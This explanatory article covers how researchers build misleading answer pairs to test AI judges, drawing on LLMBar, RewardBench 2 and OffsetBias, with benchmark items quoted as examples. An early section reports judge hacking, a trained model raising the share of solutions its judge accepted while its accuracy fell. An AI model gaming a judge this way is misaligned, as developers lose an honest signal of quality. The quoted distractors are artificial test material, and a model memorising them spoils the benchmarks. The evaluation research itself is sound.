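# Building test pairs in which the worse answer looks better, to test AI judges

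## Why judges are tested with misleading pairs

An AI judge is a model that evaluates other models' answers to an instruction, either by scoring an answer or by picking the better of two. Judges now do much of the work that human raters used to do, so researchers have begun to study how reliable they are. One way to test a judge is to show it a plain, correct answer and a polished, wrong answer to the same instruction and see which it picks. Most methods for building such pairs go back to LLMBar, a set of 419 test cases that researchers at Princeton and two other universities released in 2023.

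### What judges do

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes scoring one answer at a time from comparing two directly. The two methods can give conflicting results. A judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when comparing them side by side.

Many judges are general-purpose language models working from a written prompt. Others are reward models, which are trained to give each answer a single number. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which starts from pairs of answers and people's choices between them. If the reward model gives answers A and B the numbers r(A) and r(B), it predicts that people prefer A with probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the choices. The reward model therefore learns whatever influenced those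 choices, including people's tastes.

Judges are most visibly used to compare models. AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for studying how models learn from preferences, uses judges to compare a new model's answers with those of a fixed reference model on 805 instructions. The new model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The judges cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for crowd workers. Judges also choose training data. A model writes many answers to an instruction, a reward model ranks them, and the developer trains the model further on the top one. Finally, judges supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Training can do without a judge when a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics. For other tasks, judges and reward models remain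 the main source of reward, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

When a judge is used to compare models, its mistakes can put the wrong model on top. In training they can do more harm, because the model learns to produce what the judge wrongly likes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a very small model on school mathematics problems, with a somewhat larger model as the judge and only source of reward. The judge saw each problem and the proposed solution but no answer key. Over 150 training steps, the share of solutions to fresh problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, accuracy ended at 32%. The small model therefore had little to gain from such short training, but the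 judge's rewards seem to have caused the decline. The seven-point gap between the two runs is a rough measurement, because it rests on 200 test problems. The wrong solutions that the judge accepted looked like ordinary work. In one, from a run with a larger model and a stronger judge, every step was correct until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Some of a judge's mistakes spread further than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or admit that they did not know, in 814 runs with many different graders. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. But when graders rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions too, in 8 of 8 runs. The longer answers were not always worse, and under one judge they were more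 often right, but the habit spread because the judge rewarded it, whether or not it helped. A systematic doubt about one kind of question also spread.

Length, tone, detail and formatting can make an answer attractive whether or not it is right. Together they make up the answer's surface quality. A useful test has to measure how much a judge's verdicts depend on surface quality.

### What random pairs miss

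The obvious way to test an AI judge is to collect instructions, sample two answers to each from ordinary models, ask people which is better, and count how often the judge agrees. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) write a case of this form as (I, O1, O2, p) in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, the paper that introduced LLMBar. I is the instruction, O1 and O2 are the two answers, and p is a label, 1 or 2, for the better one. Each case is a test pair, and the answer marked by the label is the preferred answer. Zeng and colleagues also require the preferred answer to be objectively better, which random sampling cannot guarantee.

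Their main evidence that random pairs fail this condition is how often people disagree about them. They cite human agreement of 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with human votes on models' answers, and compare both figures with the 50% expected by chance. The comparison is fair for AlpacaFarm, where the crowd workers had passed a qualification test and the 66% is how often one of them matched the majority of three others. It is too harsh for MT-Bench, because *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) let labellers, mostly graduate students, declare a tie. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement is 33%. With ties excluded, agreement was 81% against a chance level of 50%. AlpacaFarm is therefore stronger evidence against crowd labels than MT-Bench.

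AlpacaFarm's figure is low partly because both answers in a pair were sampled from the same model, so they often differed very little. The guidelines also invited personal taste, with questions such as "Based on your aesthetics, which one do you prefer?" Zeng and colleagues give an example of a pair they discarded, in which the instruction was to formulate a single question that requires a yes or no answer. One answer was "Did you have lunch today?" and the other was "Did you attend the meeting?" Both follow the instruction, but the dataset labels the lunch question as better, so a judge that picks the meeting question is marked wrong without having made a mistake.

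Labels like these also reflect people's bias toward surface quality. AlpacaFarm's crowd workers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. This alone is weak evidence of bias, since the longer answer may well be better. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gives more direct evidence from an experiment that varied how assertive the answers were. Human raters preferred the assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted how they marked errors. Their overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual mistakes.

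A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends partly on which people the researchers hire to label the pairs. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers with screened experts on 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Three AI judges each agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

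Even with clear labels, many random pairs are too easy to test a judge well. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the performance gap between the two competing models widened. A strong model's answer is usually both more correct and better written than a weak model's, so a judge can reach the right verdict from the writing alone. Suppose the better answer also looks better in 80% of a random set. A judge that considers only looks would then score 80%, and nobody could tell from the score that it had ignored correctness.

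This may be part of why such sets separate judges poorly. Zeng and colleagues ran weaker and stronger judges on three earlier sets, including MT-Bench, and found that their scores were similar there but differed widely on LLMBar's harder pairs. The ambiguity remains with better models. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), eight recent models score about 89 to 94% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark built mainly around checkable faults, but 59 to 66% on Arena-Expert, which draws on users' votes. Nobody can tell from the votes alone how much of that shortfall comes from the judges' errors rather than the voters' tastes.

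### Setting looks against correctness

Misleading pairs address this by separating correctness from surface quality. In each pair, the preferred answer is correct but plain, and the other answer, called the distractor, is wrong but looks better. A judge that responds only to looks would score close to zero on these pairs, compared with 80% on the imaginary random set, while a judge that responds only to correctness would score close to 100%. Real judges fall somewhere in between, and a score below 50% suggests that something in the distractors is drawing the judge away from the right answer.

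The preferred answer in a misleading pair must actually be better, or the judge loses points for good verdicts. The worse answer must also be attractive, or the pair is as easy as a random one.

Zeng and colleagues restricted LLMBar to one criterion, whether an answer does what the instruction asks, so that one answer in each pair would be clearly worse. They chose this criterion partly because two people who disagree can usually settle the matter by rereading the instruction. They also chose it because models can pick up an engaging tone fairly easily by imitating better models, while following instructions was still hard for the strongest models of 2023. Judges that mistake an engaging tone for instruction following would steer developers towards models that sound like good assistants but don't do the task.

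In one of LLMBar's pairs, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The preferred answer is a single sentence stating that there was an independence referendum. The distractor is a paragraph that places Catalonia in northeastern Spain, praises its culture, language and economic weight, and describes the independence movement and the political tension around it, but never mentions the referendum. Nothing in the paragraph is false, so a judge that only checks facts would find no fault with it. The judge also has to notice that the paragraph doesn't answer the question.

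### What LLMBar contains

LLMBar has 100 natural pairs and 319 adversarial ones. "Adversarial" here means only that the builders looked for pairs that are difficult for judges. The worse answers still look like ordinary answers.

| Part of LLMBar | Pairs | Where the worse answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference datasets, after correction by hand |
| Neighbor | 134 | The answer to a similar instruction from the same dataset |
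| GPTInst | 92 | The answer to a similar instruction that GPT-4 invented |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, under orders to write something plausible but unhelpful |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers themselves |

The natural pairs began as a random sample from AlpacaFarm and from LLMEval², a compilation of 15 preference datasets. The researchers read every pair and repaired or discarded those without an objectively better answer. One pair they kept responds to a request for an imaginative prediction of what happens when a chicken walks into a library. In the preferred answer, the chicken explores the shelves for new books. The other answer, in which the chicken disrupts the library and may have to leave, is worse because it is more realistic when the task was to be imaginative. These pairs show how a judge handles the differences found in ordinary data when the labels are reliable.

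The Manual subset, which includes the Catalonia question, is the smallest, with only 46 pairs. The researchers wrote it after working on the other three adversarial subsets and borrowed ideas from them, to add variety that the automatic methods had not produced. Another of its pairs asks for a detailed, concrete plan for a high-school science competition. The preferred answer plans an eco-friendly alternative to plastic water bottles. The distractor plans a home-made time machine, but its tone is more polished and its format is better. To choose correctly, the judge needs to read the request carefully and know a little about the world. Writing pairs by hand gives researchers this kind of control over the flaw in the worse answer, but the labour involved helps explain why the subset is so small.

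To check whether the labels were as objective as they intended, the researchers gave 80 pairs from the whole set to co-authors who had not helped build it. Two people judged each pair, and they agreed on 94% of them.

Researchers then report a judge's accuracy and positional agreement. Accuracy is the share of its verdicts that pick the preferred answer, averaged over both orders of the two answers. Positional agreement is the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer in both orders. Chance level, the result of guessing at random, is 50% on each measure. Researchers need both because a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first also has an accuracy of 50%, but its positional agreement is zero.

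Building and using a set of misleading pairs takes six steps:

1. Make the distractor, by borrowing the answer to a similar instruction or by writing or restyling a wrong answer.
2. Choose the writers, meaning the models or people that produce the two answers. A weaker writer for the right answer and a stronger one for the distractor puts the polish on the wrong side.
3. Filter the candidates, often by keeping only the pairs that one or more chosen models judge wrongly.
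4. Check the labels by hand, and repair or drop any pair whose preferred answer is not really better.
5. Run the judge on every pair, in both orders if it compares answers side by side.
6. Read the result against chance, against human agreement, and with an eye to which models' mistakes decided what stayed in the set.

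## Using the answer to a similar instruction as the distractor

A good answer to a similar instruction makes a convenient distractor. It is usually fluent and complete because its writer was trying to answer well, and its main fault is that it answers something the user did not ask. The builder needs a neighbour instruction, which is close to the original but different enough that a right answer to it is wrong for the original. The builder can search an existing dataset for a neighbour or have a model write one. Zeng and colleagues did both for LLMBar, using search to build the Neighbor subset and a model to write the neighbours for GPTInst.

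### Searching a dataset

The search needs a large collection of instructions that already have answers. Zeng and colleagues used three collections that developers train chat models on: Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT. For an instruction I from a dataset D, the method has six steps:

1. Convert every instruction in D into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. LLMBar's builders used an embedding model called INSTRUCTOR.
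2. Measure how similar I is to every other instruction I″ in D.
3. Set aside every instruction whose similarity to I reaches a threshold, ε.
4. Take the most similar of the remaining instructions as the neighbour, I′.
5. Have a weak model answer I, and look up the answer that D already holds for I′.
6. Present both as answers to I, and label the weak model's answer as the better one.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

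I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε

Here "argmax" means the I″ that gives the largest value. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b with n numbers each, it is

sim(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Doubling every number in one of the embeddings would change nothing, because only direction counts.

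The weak model in step 5 was a version of LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, trained to follow instructions. The distractors came from better sources: an OpenAI model called text-davinci-003 in Alpaca, people in OpenAssistant and ChatGPT in ShareGPT. The distractor therefore tends to have the higher surface quality, and nobody has to generate it because it is already in the dataset.

### Setting the threshold

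Without a threshold, the search would return the closest instruction in the dataset, which is often the same request reworded. Suppose the original instruction is "List three foods that are high in iron", and the dataset contains only three other instructions. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Instruction in the dataset | Similarity to the original | Its answer in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
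| Name three iron-rich foods. | 0.96 | Lentils, spinach and beef |
| List three foods that help the body absorb iron. | 0.87 | Oranges, strawberries and peppers |
| Write a slogan for a bicycle shop. | 0.21 | Two wheels are all you need |

With ε at 0.98, all three instructions pass and the search returns the closest, "Name three iron-rich foods". The distractor is then lentils, spinach and beef, which correctly answers the original instruction. With ε at 0.50, only the bicycle shop instruction passes. Its slogan is wrong as an answer about iron, but no judge would prefer it. Any ε between 0.87 and 0.96 returns the instruction about absorbing iron. Its answer is on the right topic and in the right form, so a judge has to notice that these are not the foods the user asked for.

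Choosing ε is harder for a real dataset, because the same value has to serve every instruction. The formula compares instructions, but a good pair depends on whether the answers are interchangeable. "List three foods that are low in iron" differs from the original by a single word and might score 0.97. A threshold of 0.90 would exclude it, although its answer would be an excellent distractor. "What should I eat if my iron is low?" might score only 0.80 and pass, although its answer could easily be right for the original. A builder can choose ε by reading a sample of the pairs that different values produce, but some bad pairs will get through at any setting. Zeng and colleagues accepted this and read the pairs afterwards to catch neighbours whose answers also suited the original.

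A small dataset may also have no similar instructions left once the threshold has removed the paraphrases. The search will then return a dissimilar one, however well the builder has chosen ε.

### The cube example

Zeng and colleagues follow one pair through the whole process. The original instruction, from Alpaca, is to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The search returned another Alpaca instruction, "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" The two have the same subject and share most of their words, but the correct answer to the first is a number, while the second needs an explanation of the method.

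LLaMA-7B answered the original instruction with "144". Alpaca's answer to the similar instruction gave the formula 6s² for a cube with side s, along with some explanation. These two answers formed the candidate pair, with "144" labelled as the better one.

That label was wrong. The area is 6 × 4² = 96, not 144, and the formula would at least lead the user to the right number. The search had found a suitably similar instruction, but the method assumes that the weak model answered the original instruction correctly and doesn't check. The pair also passed an automatic filter that kept candidates on which models tended to disagree with the label, which was reasonable to do here. The builders caught the error when they read the pair, and changed 144 to 96.

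The finished pair sets a bare "96" against a fuller answer that never calculates the area. To choose correctly, a judge has to recognize that the user gave a side length and wanted a result. However, the distractor also wrongly explains the method as multiplying the side by itself twice, which does not give 6s². A judge might reject it for this error without detecting the missing calculation, and would still be scored as correct. Borrowed answers can contain mistakes of their own, so a correct verdict doesn't always show that the judge detected the mismatch with the instruction.

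### Having a model write the neighbour

For the GPTInst subset, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original instruction and asked it to write a new one that met three conditions:

- The new instruction is highly relevant to the original but different from it.
- The correct answer to the new instruction looks as much as possible like the correct answer to the original.
- The correct answer to the new instruction is nevertheless not a correct answer to the original.

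ChatGPT then answered the new instruction, and its answer became the distractor. The preferred answer came from LLaMA-7B or from the dataset.

The condition on relevance serves the same purpose as a high similarity score. The other two conditions concern the answers, which the search never compares. In principle, the conditions describe what a builder wants better than a similarity score does, because they rule out paraphrases but allow a neighbour that differs by one decisive word. They are also harder to meet, because a model has to predict the right answers to both instructions and find a pair that look alike but are not interchangeable. When the builders used ChatGPT instead of GPT-4 to write the new instructions, it failed in almost every case.

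In one GPTInst pair, the original instruction is "What does the phrase 'smaller fish to fry' mean?" GPT-4 changed "smaller" to "bigger". The preferred answer explains that the phrase is about dealing with smaller or simpler tasks before larger ones. The distractor explains that "bigger fish to fry" means having more important things to attend to. Everything in the distractor is true, and it describes a common idiom, while "smaller fish to fry" is an unusual twist on it, so a judge that favours familiar content will choose the distractor. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) later found that a range of judges favoured well-known facts and idioms over answers that fitted the instruction. But a judge can easily get this pair right by checking whether the phrase in the answer matches the one in the question, because the distractor names the wrong phrase in its first few words.

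GPT-4 wrote most of its similar instructions by replacing a phrase in the original with a related one. For example, it changed starting a conversation with a stranger to ending one politely, and a sentence about access to healthcare to one about access to education. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the GPTInst instructions were less varied than those in Neighbor.

Their published examples also show two ways a swap can go wrong. In one, GPT-4 changed a question about why people feel remorse over actions they see as immoral into one about why they feel guilt over behaviour they believe is unethical. These are nearly the same question, so a good answer to either would do for both. The other example is an age puzzle in which the speaker, at 14, was twice as old as a sister, and asks how old they are now that the sister is 14. The answer is 21. GPT-4 changed "twice" to "half" and the sister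 to a brother. The new puzzle is impossible, because the brother would have been 28 when the speaker was 14, yet he is 14 now. Fluent wording hides both problems, so a builder who only skims the new instructions will probably miss them.

### Checking that the instructions differ

Park and colleagues built their pairs to train judges rather than test them, but they used the GPTInst method with its three conditions unchanged. They drew instructions from four datasets, and GPT-4 wrote a similar instruction for each. The preferred answer came from GPT-3.5 or the dataset, and the worse one was GPT-4's answer to the similar instruction. The final collection includes 3,062 of these "off-topic" pairs.

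They added an automatic check. They showed GPT-4 the original instruction and the neighbour and had it answer YES or NO to whether the two meant the same thing. A check like this should catch the question about remorse and guilt. For a few thousand pairs, it is also much cheaper than having a person read them all.

This check has the same weakness as the similarity score, though, because it compares the instructions and not the answers. "Name a mammal" and "Name an animal that lives in the sea" are clearly different instructions, but "a dolphin" is a right answer to both. A safer check would show the model the original instruction with the proposed distractor and ask whether the distractor answers it. Park and colleagues verified that the answers were wrong in another part of their collection, where models had deliberately written mistakes into the answers. For the off-topic pairs they checked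 only the instructions, and they used GPT-4, which had also written the neighbours. If GPT-4 missed that two requests were equivalent when it wrote the second, it may miss it again when checking them.

A simpler version gets both the neighbour and its answer from a single request to a model. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) showed a model an instruction and an ordinary answer to it. They asked it to write a modified instruction that was highly relevant but not identical in meaning, then a high-quality answer to the modified instruction that would not be a good answer to the original. Because the model can see the original instruction as it writes this answer, it can avoid text that would suit both. But it has also been told to write an answer that fails the original, so it may make the fault more obvious than a writer who sees only the neighbour would. The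 same model also wrote the preferred answer, so nothing in this version gives the distractor the better style.

Wang and colleagues also compared this approach with asking for a bad answer to the original instruction. They trained a judge on each kind of pair and tested both on RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs. The judge trained on answers to similar instructions scored 83.8%, the one trained on deliberately bad answers scored 80.7%, and the starting model scored 75.4%. This is indirect evidence about test pairs, because it measures how much a judge learns from the distractors, not how well they mislead it. But it fits the reasoning behind the method, which is that an answer meant to be good probably comes closer to a plausible mistake than one meant to be bad.

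### Three distractors for each prompt

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses written neighbours in a part of the benchmark called Focus. Focus has 495 prompts, each with one on-topic answer and three off-topic ones, and the judge has to rank the on-topic answer first.

One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The preferred answer gives arguments on each side. The three distractors instead discuss the bombings' effects on international relations after the war, their environmental impact, and the difference in American public opinion before and after them. These changes to the question are less mechanical than most of the swaps in GPTInst and closer to how a person might misread it, by recognising the topic and answering the question they expected.

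The prompts came from people's real conversations with chatbots, most of them unpublished, and a language model rewrote them to introduce slight differences. The paper is vague about how this was done. The main text describes rewriting the prompt, but a table of methods lists Focus under "System Prompt Variation", which suggests that the change may have been made through a separate instruction to the model. The appendix on building the benchmark covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics and safety, but not Focus, and it does not give the rewriting prompt, so another team could not reproduce the exact procedure from the paper.

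Using three distractors instead of one lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%. It also makes small weaknesses in a judge more visible. Suppose a judge picks the right answer over any single distractor 90% of the time, and its mistakes on the three are independent. It would pick the right answer over all three 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that has misread the prompt will probably misjudge all three distractors. The true figure should therefore lie between 73% and 90%.

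Focus differs from LLMBar in two other ways. Malik and colleagues drew answers from eight models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o, and they describe no rule that assigns the preferred answer to a weaker writer. If there was no such rule, the distractors should look about as good as the preferred answer on average, not better. A judge that went only by appearance would then score about 25% on Focus, not close to zero. Focus mainly tests whether a judge notices relevance, and is a weaker test of whether polish sways it.

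The other difference is that Malik and colleagues checked by hand that the method worked but did not read all 1,485 distractors, so some may answer the original prompt after all. There are probably few bad cases, because the best reward model they tested chose the labelled answer on 98.4% of the prompts, all but about eight. A good judge could not have agreed with the labels so often if many distractors had been clearly better than the labelled answer. Some distractors could still be acceptable answers, since a judge would choose the labelled answer even if it were only slightly better.

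### Other languages

Neighbour pairs are still in use. Several 2026 papers test judges on LLMBar's four adversarial subsets, which include Neighbor and GPTInst. One of these papers, *VERA*, presents a method for improving fairly small judges. It reports an average accuracy of 65% for a judge with 8 billion parameters and 70% for one with 14 billion, compared with 60% and 57% for the strongest comparison methods. The pairs were therefore still hard enough to separate small judges three years after their release.

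Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, produced two new versions of all 419 LLMBar pairs, one in Chinese and one that mixes Chinese and English. Translating a misleading pair is riskier than translating ordinary text, because a translator trying to be helpful may correct the wrong answer. For example, the cube distractor would no longer be wrong if its translation also calculated the area for a side of 4. Yin therefore instructed the translating model, GPT-4.1 mini, to preserve every error of fact, arithmetic, formatting and instruction following. An automatic check for missing text, much shorter answers and large changes in the numbers then flagged 19 items. This check could not establish whether the meaning was preserved, and some of the flags may have been false, since a correct conversion of units also changes the numbers.

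Yin ran four judges, all smaller commercial models, on each version and gave half a point for each tie. The judges' average accuracy was as follows.

| Part of LLMBar | English | Chinese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 80.6% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| GPTInst | 85.9% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Natural | 92.7% | 87.9% | 88.6% |

Judges' scores on Neighbor and GPTInst fell by about 3.5 points in Chinese, compared with almost 5 points on the natural pairs. That suggests translation did not blur the neighbour pairs in particular, even though they depend on small differences in wording that translation can lose. "Smaller fish to fry", for example, plays on an English idiom that a Chinese reader may not know. It is still unclear how much of the overall drop comes from the judges' weaker Chinese and how much from flaws in the translations. A builder could avoid the question by searching for neighbours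 in a dataset that people wrote in Chinese, since the formula works in any language that the embedding model handles well.

In the English column, the judges did about five points better on GPTInst than on Neighbor, as one would expect if swapped phrases are easier to spot. But the subsets also differ in who wrote the distractors, so the difference in instructions may not be the only cause of the gap.

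### Conversations of several turns

LLMBar tests only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, an assistant can also drift gradually from what the user wants. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the technique of writing similar instructions to these conversations, to train a reward model. The existing datasets they looked at contained mostly single exchanges or pairs of conversations that differed only in the final answer.

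Li and colleagues start from the opening of a real conversation and continue it twice. One model plays the user and another the assistant; in their experiments, both were Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the good version, the assistant answers each new message directly. In the bad version, it first writes a modified form of the user's latest message, then a high-quality answer to that modified message. Only the answer goes into the conversation, so the assistant keeps answering something slightly different from what the user said. After up to five rounds, they label the conversation with direct answers as better. They made about 31,000 such pairs without human labelling.

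The pairs were useful for training, but turning them into a test would raise two problems. First, the simulated user writes new messages in each version, so the conversations soon contain different requests. The judge is then no longer comparing two answers to the same instruction, and one user may have asked easier questions. Second, the simulated user may react to the irrelevant answers, perhaps by repeating a question or complaining, and a judge could then find the worse conversation by looking for an annoyed user, without assessing the answers. Keeping the user's messages the same in both versions would solve this, but some of the messages would then refer to things that the assistant in the bad version had never said. The cleanest option for a test is still to keep the conversation identical up to its last message and use the answer to a similar instruction only there, even though this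 gives up the gradual drift that made longer conversations interesting.

### Are these realistic mistakes?

Some recent benchmarks don't use neighbours. *RubricEval* (2026) names LLMBar and RewardBench 2 among earlier work that creates failures by mismatching instructions and answers. It instead uses failures that arose naturally in models' answers. The judge sees one answer and one specific requirement, and decides whether the answer meets it. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) also relies on ordinary answers. It has 842 instructions, some with several turns or with standing instructions from a developer, and eight answers to each from a single model, minus a few that weren't useful for comparisons. Annotators marked which requirements each answer met, and the answers met about three-quarters of them.

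That last figure points to a weakness of neighbour pairs. When a model fails to follow an instruction, it usually does most of what the user asked but misses something, such as a word limit or one of four requested items. A neighbour's answer is wrong as a whole because it answers a different instruction. A judge could do well on neighbour pairs by checking only whether an answer addresses the question, and still overlook a missed requirement. A high score on Neighbor or Focus is therefore weak evidence that a judge will catch the more common partial failures.

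On the other hand, natural failures take a lot of work to label. The annotators for *IF-RewardBench* had to decide, requirement by requirement, what each answer had done, and their first-round agreement score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The label on a neighbour pair is usually right, and a reader can check it fairly quickly. Natural failures also don't reliably look better than the right answers, so they are a weaker test of whether surface quality sways a judge. Neighbour pairs are a good test of whether a judge compares the answer with the question at all, and some judges still often fail it. Someone choosing a judge for instructions with many detailed requirements should use natural failures as well.

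### Choosing between the two methods

| | Searching a dataset | Having a model write the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a pair | One new answer, since the distractor already exists | A new instruction, an answer to it, often a new preferred answer and a check |
| Variety | As wide as the dataset | Narrower, and often a matter of swapped phrases |
| Control | Little beyond the threshold | The builder can specify what should change, and ask for several neighbours |
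| Typical failures | Paraphrases; remote neighbours when the dataset is small | Near-synonyms; questions that make no sense; swaps that a judge can spot by matching words |

Searching suits a builder who has a large collection of real questions with good answers, such as the records of a help service. The neighbours are questions that people actually asked, and they differ in ways that prompting would not have produced. The main problem, which is easy to miss, is with public datasets. Many models have trained on collections like Alpaca, so a judge may have already seen the distractor as a model answer to the neighbour. This could make the distractor more attractive for reasons unrelated to how it reads. Malik and colleagues avoided much of this risk by using mostly unpublished prompts.

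A written neighbour is the better choice when the collection is small or when the builder wants to test a particular kind of misreading. To test whether a judge notices changed dates, for example, a builder can ask for neighbours that differ from the original only in the date. A search would find these only by luck, and a threshold strict enough to exclude paraphrases would probably exclude them too. The lack of variety may also be a smaller problem now than in 2023, when GPT-4 was the only model Zeng and colleagues found able to do the task. The atomic bomb prompt shows that a model can change which aspect of a subject a question is about, and a builder can ask for that kind of change directly.

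A builder can also combine the two methods by searching first, reading the results, and having a model write neighbours for the instructions where the search returned only paraphrases or unrelated requests. With either method, the most useful check is to read the distractor next to the original instruction, because a neighbour that looks different enough can still have an answer that fits the original.

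## Writing or restyling a wrong answer so that it looks right

Neighbour pairs mostly leave out partial mistakes. To test whether a judge catches them, a builder keeps the original instruction and makes a distractor that addresses it but contains an error. The builder can ask a strong model for a convincing wrong answer, ask for a particular kind of error, or improve the style of an answer that is already wrong.

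### Asking for a convincing wrong answer

Zeng and colleagues made the most direct request for misleading answers when they built LLMBar's GPTOut subset. They told GPT-4 to play an assistant that seems to answer correctly but doesn't really help. Its answer had to resemble a correct one as closely as possible, with a fault that a person would find hard to spot. They also told it to give only the answer, without explaining the fault.

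Most attempts were useless as distractors because GPT-4's answer was either correct or obviously wrong. The builders discarded one obviously wrong answer that was meant to explain why 4/16 is equivalent to 1/4. In it, GPT-4 wrote that the number 4 is common to the top and the bottom, as if it were "playing a game of hide and seek in the fraction".

Writing a wrong answer that looks right is hard because the two demands conflict. Simplifying 4/16, for example, takes one step, dividing the top and bottom by 4. A model can't include that step without answering correctly, and it has almost nothing else to write. Longer answers have more room for a mistake, but the model still has to work out the right answer, change it at one point and make the rest consistent with the change. Today's models are probably better at this than GPT-4 was in 2023, though short questions will still leave them little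 room.

In one successful attempt, GPT-4 answered the request "Make up a nickname for me" with the nickname "Nickname". The preferred answer asks the user for an interesting fact, since most nicknames relate to a person's life or personality. It contains no nickname, so a judge that checks only whether the task looks done will choose the distractor.

The label is debatable, though, because a user who wanted any nickname did get one. The label in another GPTOut pair is even more debatable. The instruction lists the numbers 1 to 8 and asks for a sentence that reflects their order. The preferred answer lists the numbers and says that someone counted them in ascending order. The distractor says that the sequence starts with the smallest number and ends with the largest. Zeng and colleagues consider this incomplete, but it is a sentence and it does reflect the order. When the fault in a generated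 answer is this subtle, people may disagree about whether it exists.

GPT-4's scores as a judge are consistent with this worry. The prompt that gave it the best overall result raised its accuracy on LLMBar's other three adversarial subsets by 9 to 21 points over a plain prompt. On GPTOut, the same prompt lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 72.3%. GPTOut has only 47 pairs, so the drop amounts to four verdicts out of 94, but the lack of improvement is harder to dismiss and could be partly due to disputable labels.

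### Asking for a particular kind of error

Park and colleagues wanted wrong answers that would exploit specific biases in judges, such as a preference for long answers. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a chosen bias, but had difficulty getting ones that were also hard enough to reject. It worked better to specify the error and leave the style to GPT-4, which tended to make its answers attractive anyway.

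They call this the erroneous response method. It uses a separate prompt for each of five kinds of error, and each prompt includes a worked example that answers the instruction "Describe a type of bird".

| Kind of error | Example of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Wrong fact | A full description of the kookaburra, with its call, plumage and diet, that makes it a native of Korea |
| Incomplete answer | One sentence saying that the kookaburra is medium-sized and native to Australia |
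| Irrelevant material | The same sentence, followed by a passage on why tourists visit Australia |
| Missing essentials | A general account of what birds are, with no particular type |
| Departure from the instruction | The same general account |

The prompts reuse much of the wording from GPTOut, but they make the model explain its plan before it writes. To write an answer that lacks essentials, for example, the model first lists the points that a good answer needs and then leaves some out. Planning a definite fault should help the model avoid both of GPTOut's usual failures.

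The five examples vary in quality as distractors. The Korean kookaburra is the best, because everything else in the description sounds right and a judge has to know that the bird comes from Australia to spot the error. The single sentence is too plain to mislead a judge through its style, and it arguably does describe a type of bird, if briefly. The last two kinds of error have the same example answer, so they overlap. A builder who wants to report a judge's accuracy on each kind would need stricter definitions.

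GPT-4 wrote 4,398 of the finished distractors and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote 1,044. The preferred answers came from existing datasets. To remove distractors that were accidentally correct, Park and colleagues showed GPT-4 each distractor with its instruction and asked whether it was correct, YES or NO. They also dropped pairs that two judges both got right, which removed many obvious errors.

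The YES or NO question examines the answer itself, unlike their check on neighbour instructions. But it discards any error that GPT-4 fails to recognise, and those errors would be the most useful for testing a strong judge. A builder avoids this problem where a program can check the answer. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of formal mathematical proofs, uses named errors that a program can check. One example is based on a proof that if a < b and b < c, then a < c. The wrong version swaps the two assumptions, which is easy to overlook in a line of code. In another, friendly comments explain each step of a proof, but the last step applies the wrong rule. A proof checker rejects both, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

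### Restyling an answer that is already wrong

Park and colleagues had trouble when they asked for an error and a bias together. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from answers that are already wrong and having a model rewrite them. The model may alter the tone, emphasis and reasoning, but it must keep the final answer word for word. It should also keep the length about the same, unless the bias concerns length.

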